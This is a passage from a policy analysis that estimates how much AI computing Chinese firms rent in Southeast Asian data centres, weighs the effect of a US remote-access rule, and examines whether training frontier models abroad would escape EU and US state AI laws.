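The most important input was ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor. Zakaria added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, drawing on tender documents and other reports. He then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is a guess, and running the simulation more times doesn't make it more accurate.

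New evidence can change such an estimate substantially. Zakaria's simulation of chip smuggling in 2025 initially gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents. The median rose to 312,000 after he included the case American prosecutors brought against people linked to Super Micro. The discovery of one large lease could similarly raise the rental estimate.

King calculated a lower and an upper bound without using a simulation. For the lower bound, she added up the rentals that journalists had reported. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left about 16 million. She then subtracted the computing that American frontier developers use, which left 11 million. Sorting through a category of unidentified buyers reduced the total to 9 million.

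The upper bound of 9 million H100-equivalents is therefore all the computing power that anyone could rent commercially, and China could be using that much only if no other customer rented any. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000, provided the press reports are accurate. It could be higher or lower, because journalists miss some leases and report others that never begin, such as Tencent's with Oracle.

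Sales data can't narrow King's range much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates how many chips each large cloud company owns, and cautions against assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic rent all the capacity of the clouds they use. But it doesn't identify who rents the rest. Supply-side counts can also include the same chip twice. Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's work on smuggling suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. A researcher using import records would count the missing chips as available to rent in Malaysia, while a researcher of smuggling might count them in China.

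### Counting from the demand side

In April, Nick Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk how many chips China would need to do all its AI work, without knowing Zakaria's result. He estimated that running every Chinese chatbot, business service, recommender and surveillance system takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working without pause. Because chips for such services are busy only about 55% of the time, China would need the equivalent of 431,000.

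For training, he started from the 2,788,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised the figure by half, suspecting that Chinese companies understate what they use. He then estimated how many runs other developers carry out, which brought the total to 298 million H100-hours a year. If each training chip supplies 2,336 useful hours a year, China needs 128,000 of them. Finally, he assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment:

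(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

This is almost exactly Zakaria's total, and ChinaTalk took the match as a sign that both might be roughly right. Corvino more cautiously noted that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Most of his total comes from the last step, dividing by 20%, which multiplies the result by five. He based the 20% on conversations and the range that other people use. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

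The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. Corvino divides by 0.55 to allow for inference chips that are waiting for requests, then by 0.20, which he defines as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment. That share would already account for the waiting chips. His training figure works out to an average of about 34,000 H100s in use over a year. Adding these to the 237,000 and dividing only by 0.20 gives about 1.4 million, half his published total.

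A demand-side count estimates the total computing China uses, and the amount rented is that total minus the computing inside China. Zakaria found about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Subtracting that from Corvino's central total leaves about 1 million for rentals, but Corvino's low total leaves almost nothing and his high one leaves 3.8 million. Because this range is so wide, the close match between the two articles is poor evidence that China rents a million.

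### Why the shares differ

Between April and November, ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing rose by about a sixth, but the rented share fell from more than a third to about a fifth because the estimated total grew much more. Excluding rentals, the estimate of computing inside China rose from 1.8 million H100-equivalents to about 4.8 million. Chinese factories and smugglers could hardly have added 3 million in seven months, so most of the increase probably comes from the new estimation model. The Institute for Progress's estimate is between the two, at 3.6 million.

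The rented share rises to a third when ChinaTalk counts only computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. That implies a total of about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, 1.2 million of them rented. Rented chips make up a larger share here because they tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk has evidently dropped its earlier doubts about network delay, since the November model counts rented chips as suitable for such training.

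King and ChinaTalk both rely on Epoch AI's chip data and on press reports, often about the same few companies, so their agreement on around 1 million is weak confirmation. Electricity use offers a rough check. According to ChinaTalk, SemiAnalysis had predicted before the rule that overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies would double by 2029 to nearly 4 gigawatts, so they must have been leasing about 2 gigawatts. At 10 kilowatts for a server of eight H100s, that would run 1.6 million H100s. Cooling and ordinary processors surely take some of the power, which lowers that figure, but newer chips do more work per watt, which raises it. This evidence makes a figure of around 1 million plausible, but not one of 9 million.

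The Institute for Progress expected rentals to grow much faster than the rest of China's computing capacity, supplying 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents it forecast China would add in 2027. That would nearly triple the amount rented in about a year. Even allowing for better chips, this is faster growth than SemiAnalysis's forecast that power will double by 2029 implies. Both forecasts predate the remote access rule, so they describe growth the rule might prevent.

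### What is known about the tenants

The French bank Natixis estimated that 32% of the data-centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, in a report covered on 23 November by The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. This base case uses the owners and tenants Natixis could identify. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%.

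Natixis estimates China's share of the region's data centres, including ones with no AI chips, while ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress estimate the rented share of China's computing power. Natixis's upper bound is unrealistic, since many companies from other countries keep their leases private. Its base case may include space that a China-linked landlord rents to an American company, because Natixis considers owners as well as tenants.

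The shares for individual countries are more useful. Natixis puts Malaysia and Thailand above 45% and Singapore at around 15%. If Johor's data centres are of average size, the Straits Times' figures imply that ByteDance alone leases about 54% of Malaysia's capacity (90% of the 60% that is in Johor). That is compatible with Natixis's figure for Malaysia, though the companies haven't confirmed the information behind either estimate.

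Southeast Asia hosts about two thirds of the computing that China rents abroad, according to Natixis. ChinaTalk reports that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne owns two of them, and the American investment firm Bain Capital owns the third through Bridge Data Centres. Epoch AI's tracking probably misses many smaller leases elsewhere. Natixis also mentions deals in Japan and ByteDance's data centres in Finland.

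Knowledge of those Johor sites rests on several inferences. ChinaTalk infers that ByteDance is the unnamed customer behind 69% of DayOne's revenue, which is very likely right because few companies fit DayOne's description of the customer. But DayOne's revenue comes from running data centres, so it shows how much the customer spends, not how many AI chips it uses, let alone whether it trains models there.

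The later inferences matter because most of the visible rentals are at these sites. ChinaTalk calculates that tracked capacity in Johor and Batam grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, but describes the tenants only as "likely Chinese". If TikTok uses DayOne's buildings for ordinary processors, as The Straits Times' source said, part of that growth may not be AI computing.

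Leases that the press has described in detail account for little of the total. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Each B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the lease covers about 37,500 H100-equivalents. It would take 32 leases of that size to reach 1.2 million.

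### The forecast of a six-month delay

ChinaTalk forecasts that the remote access rule will make China reach a given level of frontier computing power about six months later than it would have without the rule. ChinaTalk's model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including rented ones.

The estimated delay depends mainly on the share of Chinese rentals that the rule stops. Each additional ten percentage points adds slightly more than a month to the delay at the end of 2028. A six-month delay therefore implies that the rule stops somewhat more than half of the rentals. If it stopped all of them, the delay would be about a year or a little less.

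A simpler calculation helps to test this rule of thumb. Suppose the rule stopped every rental at once, which would cut China's frontier computing power from 3.6 million H100-equivalents to 2.4 million. Suppose also that the remainder grew at the rate that the Institute for Progress forecasts for all China's computing power, from 4.6 million to 8.8 million in a year. Then

delay in months = 12 × ln(3.6 ÷ 2.4) ÷ ln(8.8 ÷ 4.6) ≈ 7.5

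Stopping half of the rentals would cause a delay of about 3.4 months. Both results are lower than ChinaTalk's estimate of six months, but they measure the loss of today's rentals, while ChinaTalk's is a projection to the end of 2028. If rentals would otherwise have grown faster than the rest of China's computing power, as the Institute for Progress expected, losing them would set China back further. Six months is reasonable on that assumption but somewhat high without it.

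Reach depends on how many rentals the rule covers, how many licences BIS approves and how much activity escapes detection. In ChinaTalk's judgment, the rule covers nearly all visible rented frontier computing. Suppose it covers 95% of rentals, BIS refuses licences for 80% of those, and a quarter of the refused rentals continue anyway through intermediaries. Reach is then 57%, and the delay is about six months. If BIS refuses only half, reach drops to 36% and the delay to around four months.

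Nobody knows these numbers yet, and ChinaTalk attributes about half of the spread in its results to uncertainty about reach. BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year. Because so much capacity is in three Johor sites, BIS's decisions on a handful of applications could largely determine whether the forecast comes true.

The rule will be hard to apply to DayOne's sites because it exempts commercial recommender systems, and the company's largest customer runs a video platform. On ChinaTalk's podcast, Chris McGuire said that a broad reading could turn the exemption into "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". A rough benchmark is Corvino's estimate that the recommenders of China's big domestic apps use 30,000 H100-equivalents constantly, or about 55,000 chips at 55% utilisation. TikTok's foreign users would add to that, but officials should be suspicious of claims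 that recommenders need several hundred thousand chips.

Intermediaries could also reduce the rule's reach. At one point Megaspeed was due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from Bridge, enough to power about 55,000 H100s, not counting cooling. And the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this but asks whether Chinese developers will start renting in Virginia on a large scale. If BIS leaves the gap open, the rule could move many rentals to the United States rather than stop them.

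ChinaTalk is also unsure whether the Commerce Department wants to enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. About a week after BIS issued the rule, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had stepped down as chief executive during a scandal over diverted chips. ChinaTalk sees this as a reason to doubt that the department will act against Nvidia's customers.

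Even a six-month delay in computing power wouldn't put American models six months further ahead, although ChinaTalk's headline describes the gain as "AI lead". The article says the capability gap is probably narrower than the computing gap. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that the Institute for Progress would expect America's 16-fold advantage in training computing to produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cancels about half of this. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months of lead. Six months of growth at the institute's forecast rate is a little under half a doubling. On these figures, the rule would add about a month and a half to the American lead, or less than a month after accounting for distillation. This conversion is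 at most a rough guide because it relies on a single data point. It also leaves out the rule's effect on China's ability to run models for large numbers of users, which rented chips also support.

Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report of 26 November that the Chinese developer Zhipu was late with its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned to release that month. One source said the new restrictions could push the release into 2027. But the rule had been in force for only a week by the date of the report, and existing providers have until 17 February to get licences, so something else probably caused at least the first part of the delay.

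A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on foreign data centres more than other Chinese developers do. An average delay of six months could therefore include a serious setback for one company and very little delay for DeepSeek, which has worked with Huawei on Chinese chips.

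### Whether rentals should be restricted

Supporters of restriction argue that renting lets Chinese developers use chips that American law prevents them from buying. The Institute for Progress called for tighter limits on China's access to foreign clouds, and another Washington think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wants stricter checks on who customers are and who owns them. ChinaTalk calls the remote access rule a landmark.

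They are right about the amount of computing involved. King notes that the United States has reportedly capped H200 licences at 75,000 chips per customer, while rentals had no cap when she wrote in May. A pool of 1.2 million H100-equivalents is sixteen times that cap, if each H200 is counted as one H100, and about as much computing power as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment says at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. It is less clear how much this computing improves Chinese models, since they have stayed within about half a year of American models even though China has far less computing power.

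One argument against restriction is that, for the United States, rented chips are the safest kind for a rival to use. As Egan and Heim pointed out, a provider can cut off a customer, but an exporter can't recall a chip. Oracle, for example, cancelled Tencent's lease. If Chinese developers have to move to smuggled or Chinese-made chips, the United States loses that power over them.

The figures support part of this argument. Chinese rentals are concentrated in a few sites that depend on American-designed chips, so cutting them off should be fairly easy. But the threat of a cutoff does little against a developer that has already finished training and taken the model home. It also works only if someone knows what the customer is doing, and American officials were still trying to find out how the rentals worked in August 2026. Zakaria suggested in ChinaTalk that providers be required to identify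 their Chinese customers even if the government had no plans to obstruct them. That would preserve the option of cutting customers off and replace some of the guesses in the estimates with records.

The second objection concerns the countries that host the data centres. The Carnegie Endowment reports that industry groups and foreign governments resisted the Remote Access Security Act because they were wary of giving Washington sweeping powers over an international service. Natixis thinks the new rule could deal a "body blow" to the region's data-centre boom. Carnegie reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power under construction there for five to seven years.

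Operators who borrowed heavily are the most exposed to losing Chinese tenants. In an example from Natixis, reported by The Business Times, the owner of a B200 cluster funded mostly by debt must rent it out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. If a Chinese tenant renting a third of the chips left, occupancy would fall to 67% at best. Lenders have already frozen a $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware that ByteDance was to use.

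The wider damage looks smaller. Data centres make up an estimated 3% to 5% of lending at Singapore's three largest banks, so Natixis expects slower lending to the sector rather than trouble at the banks. US private equity firms would bear some of the losses because they own four of the region's ten largest operators. American cloud companies may take over the empty space, but Natixis says it's unclear how much of the Chinese demand other customers will replace.

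Some of this harm comes from the rule's separate licence requirement for chips going to the four countries, which burdens even Malaysian operators that have no Chinese tenants. A government could restrict rentals to Chinese companies without that requirement, so the objection is partly to how BIS designed the rule.

The last objection is that restriction helps Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers. In the short run, they can't make enough chips to benefit much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei would produce only about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about its output. Epoch AI considers the shortage of high-bandwidth memory the main obstacle, and more orders from ByteDance won't increase the supply. The remote access rule also tightened checks on foreign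 factories that make chips for Chinese designers, and TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments.

However, Huawei's output matters more to China than a comparison with Nvidia suggests. In an article for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, or between an eighth and a third of the computing power ChinaTalk estimates China rents. Huawei couldn't replace the rentals in a year, but it might over several years if its chips can sustain long training runs.

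Smuggling is a faster but expensive substitute. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market in early November, before the rule took effect.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but that moving to domestic chips could later make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Beijing was pressing companies to buy Chinese chips before the rule, so Huawei would probably have gained many of these customers without it, but more slowly.

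## Whether training abroad would free a licensed developer from its own country's law

When Alibaba or ByteDance rents chips in Malaysia, it avoids a foreign government's controls. American officials can't summon Alibaba's engineers in Hangzhou or stop the company selling a model in China, so they put pressure on the companies that make, ship and host the chips. The Chinese government could summon the engineers and block the sale, but it has no known rule against training abroad apart from its limits on exporting data. A Chinese developer can therefore announce its new model as soon as the weights are in China.

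A licensed developer that rented computing abroad would be avoiding its own government, but most of its staff would still be at home. In the hard-drive case, for example, the engineers prepared the job in China before flying to Malaysia. A home regulator could question those staff, collect fines from the company's domestic assets and keep the model off the home market. A developer that had trained without a required licence would also have to explain where its new model came from, or hide it.

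These powers are useful only if the law applies to what the developer did. A regulator can't punish a company for training in Malaysia without a licence if the law requires one only for training at home. Whether training abroad frees a developer from its own country's law therefore depends on what connection to the country the law requires.

### The facts that a law can attach to

Renting abroad makes the most difference under a law that applies based on where training takes place, because the developer only has to move the training run, not the rest of the company. But the place of training is ambiguous when the chips are in Johor and the people who choose the data, write the program and start the run are in Paris. A law on training runs "on computers in France" would not apply to this run, but a law on "developing a model in France" probably would, because much of the development happened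 in Paris.

A law can instead apply according to the developer's seat or nationality and cover every company headquartered in the country, wherever it trains, so renting abroad would not free the developer from it. Governments already regulate their own companies' conduct abroad in other fields. American anti-bribery law, for example, covers payments that American companies make to foreign officials. The developer could still avoid the law by having a different company do the training, such as a subsidiary in Singapore that signs the lease and owns the weights. To prevent this, the law needs a test of control, such as the ultimate-parent test in the American chip controls. To avoid the law, the developer would then have to move its headquarters or give up control of the subsidiary.

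Many laws apply where someone offers or uses a model. Renting computing abroad doesn't avoid these laws either, since a developer needs the same permission to sell a model in France whether it trained the model in Johor or Paris. But such laws apply only after training has finished, and they may never apply to a model that the developer keeps for itself or sells only in other countries. That may be acceptable if legislators worry mainly about what the public can do with a model, but a rule on sales comes too late to prevent theft of the weights or a developer losing control of a model before release.

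The cloud provider's nationality could matter too. France could order French cloud companies to refuse unlicensed developers in all their data centres, including those in Malaysia. A developer could avoid this order by renting from a Malaysian or American company. Such a rule is therefore most useful to a country whose companies own much of the world's rentable computing, mainly the United States.

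### What the AI laws in force cover

The European Union's AI Act applies mainly on the basis of where a model is placed on the market, and the location of the chips is irrelevant to this test. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the Act covers providers who place general-purpose AI models on the market in the Union, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". That copy of the text is headed with the name of the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the Act in 2026.

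A developer can't avoid the Act by getting another company to train the model. Under the definition in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*, a provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Bringing the finished weights into the EU has no separate legal effect. The Act places duties on importers, but the law firm Freshfields points out that these apply to AI systems, such as chatbots or recruitment tools, and not to the general-purpose models inside them.

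Once a model is on the EU market, Article 53 requires its provider to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds the systemic-risk duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask the provider to withdraw the model.

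California's SB 53 applies to developers based on the training they do, and doesn't mention where the training happens. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't get below the threshold by doing the main run in one country and the later stages in another. Read literally, the law covers a company that trained in Johor and has never had a customer in California, though a court would be unlikely to apply it that broadly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* takes the more practical view that the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states,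 and in effect that is every major developer in the world.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who tell the state's attorney general that their company has broken the law. This could matter for offshore training because a safety engineer in San Francisco would probably know about a large run in Johor, even if the data centre's operator did not know what its tenant was doing.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the most explicit territorial clause. The act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, a limit that California's law lacks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the clause could protect the act from a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state can burden trade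 with other states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended act, a substantial overhaul of the December 2025 version, on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the act, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. The act doesn't define "operating", but the word should cover a company that runs a model in Manhattan for its own staff. It doesn't define "developed" either, but the phrase "in part" makes it hard to argue that engineers in Manhattan who control chips in Johor are developing nothing in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law more narrowly, as applying to developers who make their models available in New York, which leaves out development and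 operation. On the wording of the act, a New York developer that rented chips abroad would still be covered unless it moved its engineers, gave up its New York customers and stopped using the model in its New York offices.

Training through a subsidiary might not help the developer much. Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* reports that the earlier version of the act let regulators look past a corporate structure that a developer had set up in bad faith. The 2026 text has no such clause, but its definition of a "person" includes a group of persons "acting in concert", which could describe a parent and subsidiary that train a model together. The heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the act counts the revenue of companies under common control, so a developer can't avoid those duties by giving the training to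 a subsidiary with no sales.

Illinois's SB 315 became law as *Public Act 0538*. Its definitions, which appear in an earlier text of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, closely follow California's. Like the other two states, Illinois requires large developers to report their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. It also requires an annual independent audit, which might reveal an offshore training run if the auditor looked at the company's computing bills.

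None of the four laws places its main duties on the cloud provider. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's RAISE Act. A Malaysian data centre that rents chips to a New York developer has no duties under the Act, even if it is American-owned.

### Whether anyone needs permission to train

None of these four laws requires a developer to ask for permission before training, though New York's and Illinois's come closest. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners. Each state's regulator publishes a list of the companies that have filed, but it doesn't examine the model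 or approve the filing. Neither statute specifically requires the statement to include the place of training, although both regulators can ask for more information.

The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of any unpaid costs. A developer that failed to file throughout a 122-day training run would owe $122,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1% of the roughly $140 million that the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost. Avoiding a penalty that small is unlikely to be a reason to train in Malaysia.

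A provider that notifies the Commission under the EU Act doesn't have to wait for an answer. China is stricter, but only about public releases. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that are offered to the public and could influence opinion. They don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Alibaba therefore has the same duties for its public services whether it trains the model in Hangzhou or Malaysia.

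The American government has controlled at least one release without a licensing law. In mid-2026 OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the Trump administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says this shows government approval for releases becoming a formal practice. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it depends on the government's goodwill in many ways, as Oracle did when it gave up its lease to Tencent. It would have depended on that goodwill just as much if it had trained GPT-5.6 in Malaysia.

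No country appears to have a law in force that requires permission to begin training a frontier model. The question of whether a licensed developer could escape its own country's law by training abroad is therefore largely about proposed laws.

### What the proposals attach to

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the US Department of Energy and hand over their code, training data, weights and architecture details on request. The fine for refusing would be at least $1 million a day, a thousand times the daily penalty in New York. Over 122 days, the minimum fine would come to $122 million, nearly the cost of the chips for the training run.

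Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit their models before making them available to the marketplace. An American developer could train in Malaysia without asking anyone, but it would have to put the model through the programme's test before selling it at home, just as if it had trained in Texas. The bill would do less to restrain a developer that wanted the model only for its own research.

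A more recent bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers a broader range of uses. Jay Obernolte introduced it with a text dated 22 July. It applies to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" (foreign commerce is trade between the United States and other countries) that have trained a frontier model. It covers models that a company makes available or uses in such commerce, so internal use can count. The bill would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers' precautions. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.

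Renting abroad could even subject a developer to more of this bill by helping to make it a "large" developer. A large developer is one that, over three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That spending includes payments in foreign commerce, so an American company's rent to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, would count towards the billion.

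California came closer to regulating the start of training. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, aimed at models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers would have had to set up governance programmes before they began training. They would not have had to wait for the state's approval. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The same committee later described SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

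Another of Hawley's bills, S. 321, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, uses the developer's nationality. A legislative tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists it as a prohibition on American developers. The bill concerns AI work connected with China, so it would not require a licence for a training run in Malaysia. But a licensing law could also be based on nationality, and it would then cover American developers wherever they rented chips.

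Congress may also limit which activities states can regulate. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would still let states regulate the use of AI within their borders but not how developers build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States could not require a licence for training under such a law. Federal duties would apply instead, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

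### A European developer in Malaysia

Suppose a company in Munich rents 24,000 H100s in Malaysia for a little over four months and trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold above which the American state laws apply. The company and its affiliates earn more than $500 million a year, and all its engineers work in Munich. Its legal obligations then depend on what it does with the model.

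If the company sells the model in the EU, the AI Act applies in full, even though the model was trained in Malaysia. The model was trained with ten times the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission and comply with Articles 53 and 55. The American state laws don't apply in practice if the model has no users, developers or operations in those states, although California's wording makes this arguable.

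If the company sells the model only outside the EU, the duties on general-purpose models don't apply, even though its headquarters are in Munich, because it has not placed the model on the Union market. Part of Article 2 covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU, and White & Case (2024) lists such use among the things that bring a provider under the Act. That clause applies to AI systems rather than models, and only to companies outside the EU. A firm in Singapore that built a translation service on the Munich company's model and sold the translations in France could be covered, while the Munich company would still have no duties for the model itself.

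Selling to American customers would subject the Munich company to the state laws. If it offers the model to users in New York, it must publish a transparency report, file a disclosure statement and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days to report such incidents. If the company sells only in Malaysia and the Gulf, none of the four laws clearly applies, so a European company could train a very large model and sell it abroad without complying with any of them. It would avoid the laws by giving up the European and American markets, and could do so even if it trained the model in Munich instead of Malaysia.

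Internal use is the hardest case. Suppose the company never sells the model but uses it in Munich to write code and run experiments. Article 2 covers general-purpose models that a provider places on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Under the preamble, the duties on models also should not apply to a company's own model in purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The company's coding and experiments would probably fall outside these duties.

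White & Case reads the Act more broadly, as covering a provider that supplies a model for its own use in the EU market. Article 2 doesn't support this reading well, because it mentions putting AI systems into service, but for models it mentions only placing them on the market. The Act still covers some internal uses. If the company builds a tool on the model to sort job applications, it has put an AI system into service in the EU, and the rules for high-risk systems apply to the tool.

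The American state laws deal with internal use more directly. If the Munich company opened an office in New York and its staff there ran the model, the model would be operating partly in New York, so the company would have to file a statement and, normally every three months, send the state summaries of its risk assessments for internal use. A developer in San Francisco that trained in Malaysia and kept the model to itself would have a similar reporting duty under SB 53, because that law applies to whoever trained the model.

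In each of these situations, the Munich company would have the same duties under these laws if it had trained the model at home. This could change if the EU required a licence. The table shows whether the company would need one if it rented from a Malaysian provider.

| Activity that requires an EU licence | Sale in the EU | Sale only elsewhere | Internal use in Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chips in the EU | No | No | No |
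| Developing a model in the EU, including engineers' work there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training anywhere, by a company with its seat in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Placing a model on the EU market | Yes | No | No |
| Training on chips from an EU cloud provider | No | No | No |

Renting in Malaysia exempts the company from needing a licence only if the law depends on where the chips are or on the nationality of their provider. The answers in the other rows would be the same if the company trained the model in Munich.

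A licence based on the company's seat has the widest coverage in this example, but it would let an American or Chinese developer sell its models in the EU without the licence that a European rival needs. Legislators would probably want to cover sales in the EU as well, so that foreign developers face the same requirement. A single law can apply on several grounds, as New York's does with developing, deploying and operating.

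### Would a licence drive training abroad?

Opponents of AI regulation have long argued that it drives developers away. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. He added that the technology industry had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and that it had not come true.

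Kwon and Wiener were arguing about whether companies would relocate. The argument that regulation drives developers away is stronger for training runs, because a developer can rent chips abroad without moving its staff or giving up customers. The chips cost about the same wherever they are, the finished weights are easy to bring home, and Chinese companies have already shown that the logistics work, at least for runs of moderate size.

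Waiting for a licence could also be expensive. Suppose a developer has leased 24,000 H100s at two dollars an hour each and the regulator takes three months to decide. The developer either pays about $104 million for chips it can't use for the planned run, or gives them up and loses its place in the queue. It may also lose three months to a competitor in a country with no such requirement. A developer facing these losses would at least ask its lawyers whether a cluster in Johor fell outside the rule.

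Wiener's reply is right about laws that apply to developers because they do business in the territory. Under the EU Act, the three state laws and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer that wants to sell at home gains nothing by training abroad. It would have the same duties, plus the extra trouble of working on someone else's machines. A developer could avoid these laws by leaving the market, but that is a much bigger sacrifice than renting chips in another country, and it doesn't require moving any training.

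Kwon's concern is stronger if a law requires permission for training on domestic chips. Any developer who disliked the requirement could easily avoid it by training abroad, and the country could lose data-centre business without making anyone safer. This is a good reason not to write the law that way, but it isn't a good argument against licensing in general, because the same government could require permission from any company that develops models within its territory or has its headquarters there.

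A licence based on headquarters might still affect where people start companies. Staff, investors and government contracts make it expensive for an established developer to move, but founders can choose a country before they have these. The effect would take years to appear and would be hard to separate from the effects of taxes, visas and access to capital. OpenAI went along with the American government's informal control over GPT-5.6, but this doesn't establish whether a licence would influence founders. That control applied to one release by a company with deep ties to the United States, and it didn't require OpenAI to ask before training.

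Governments could also reduce the gain from moving by accepting each other's requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill that legislators have only introduced, would treat a developer as complying if it agreed to follow the EU's safety and security requirements. A developer already following those requirements would then have less reason to look for a country with none. This wouldn't help with a developer that didn't want to meet any standard.

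A developer that needs a licence to train has the most to gain from training abroad if it doesn't plan to sell the model. Selling a powerful new model at home would give the regulator an obvious reason to ask how it was made, which the developer avoids by using the model only to speed up its own research. If the licence requirement covers companies based in the country, training abroad without a licence would still be illegal, but the government might learn of the training run only from an employee, an auditor or the data centre that rented out the chips.

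## What happened when other rules could be avoided by moving the computing

No country is known to require a licence to start training a frontier model, so there is no record of developers going abroad to avoid one. Cases involving other rules include a company whose model was trained outside the reach of English copyright law, bitcoin miners who shipped their machines out of China to escape a ban, and factories that moved or stayed when pollution rules became stricter.

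### Getty Images v Stability AI

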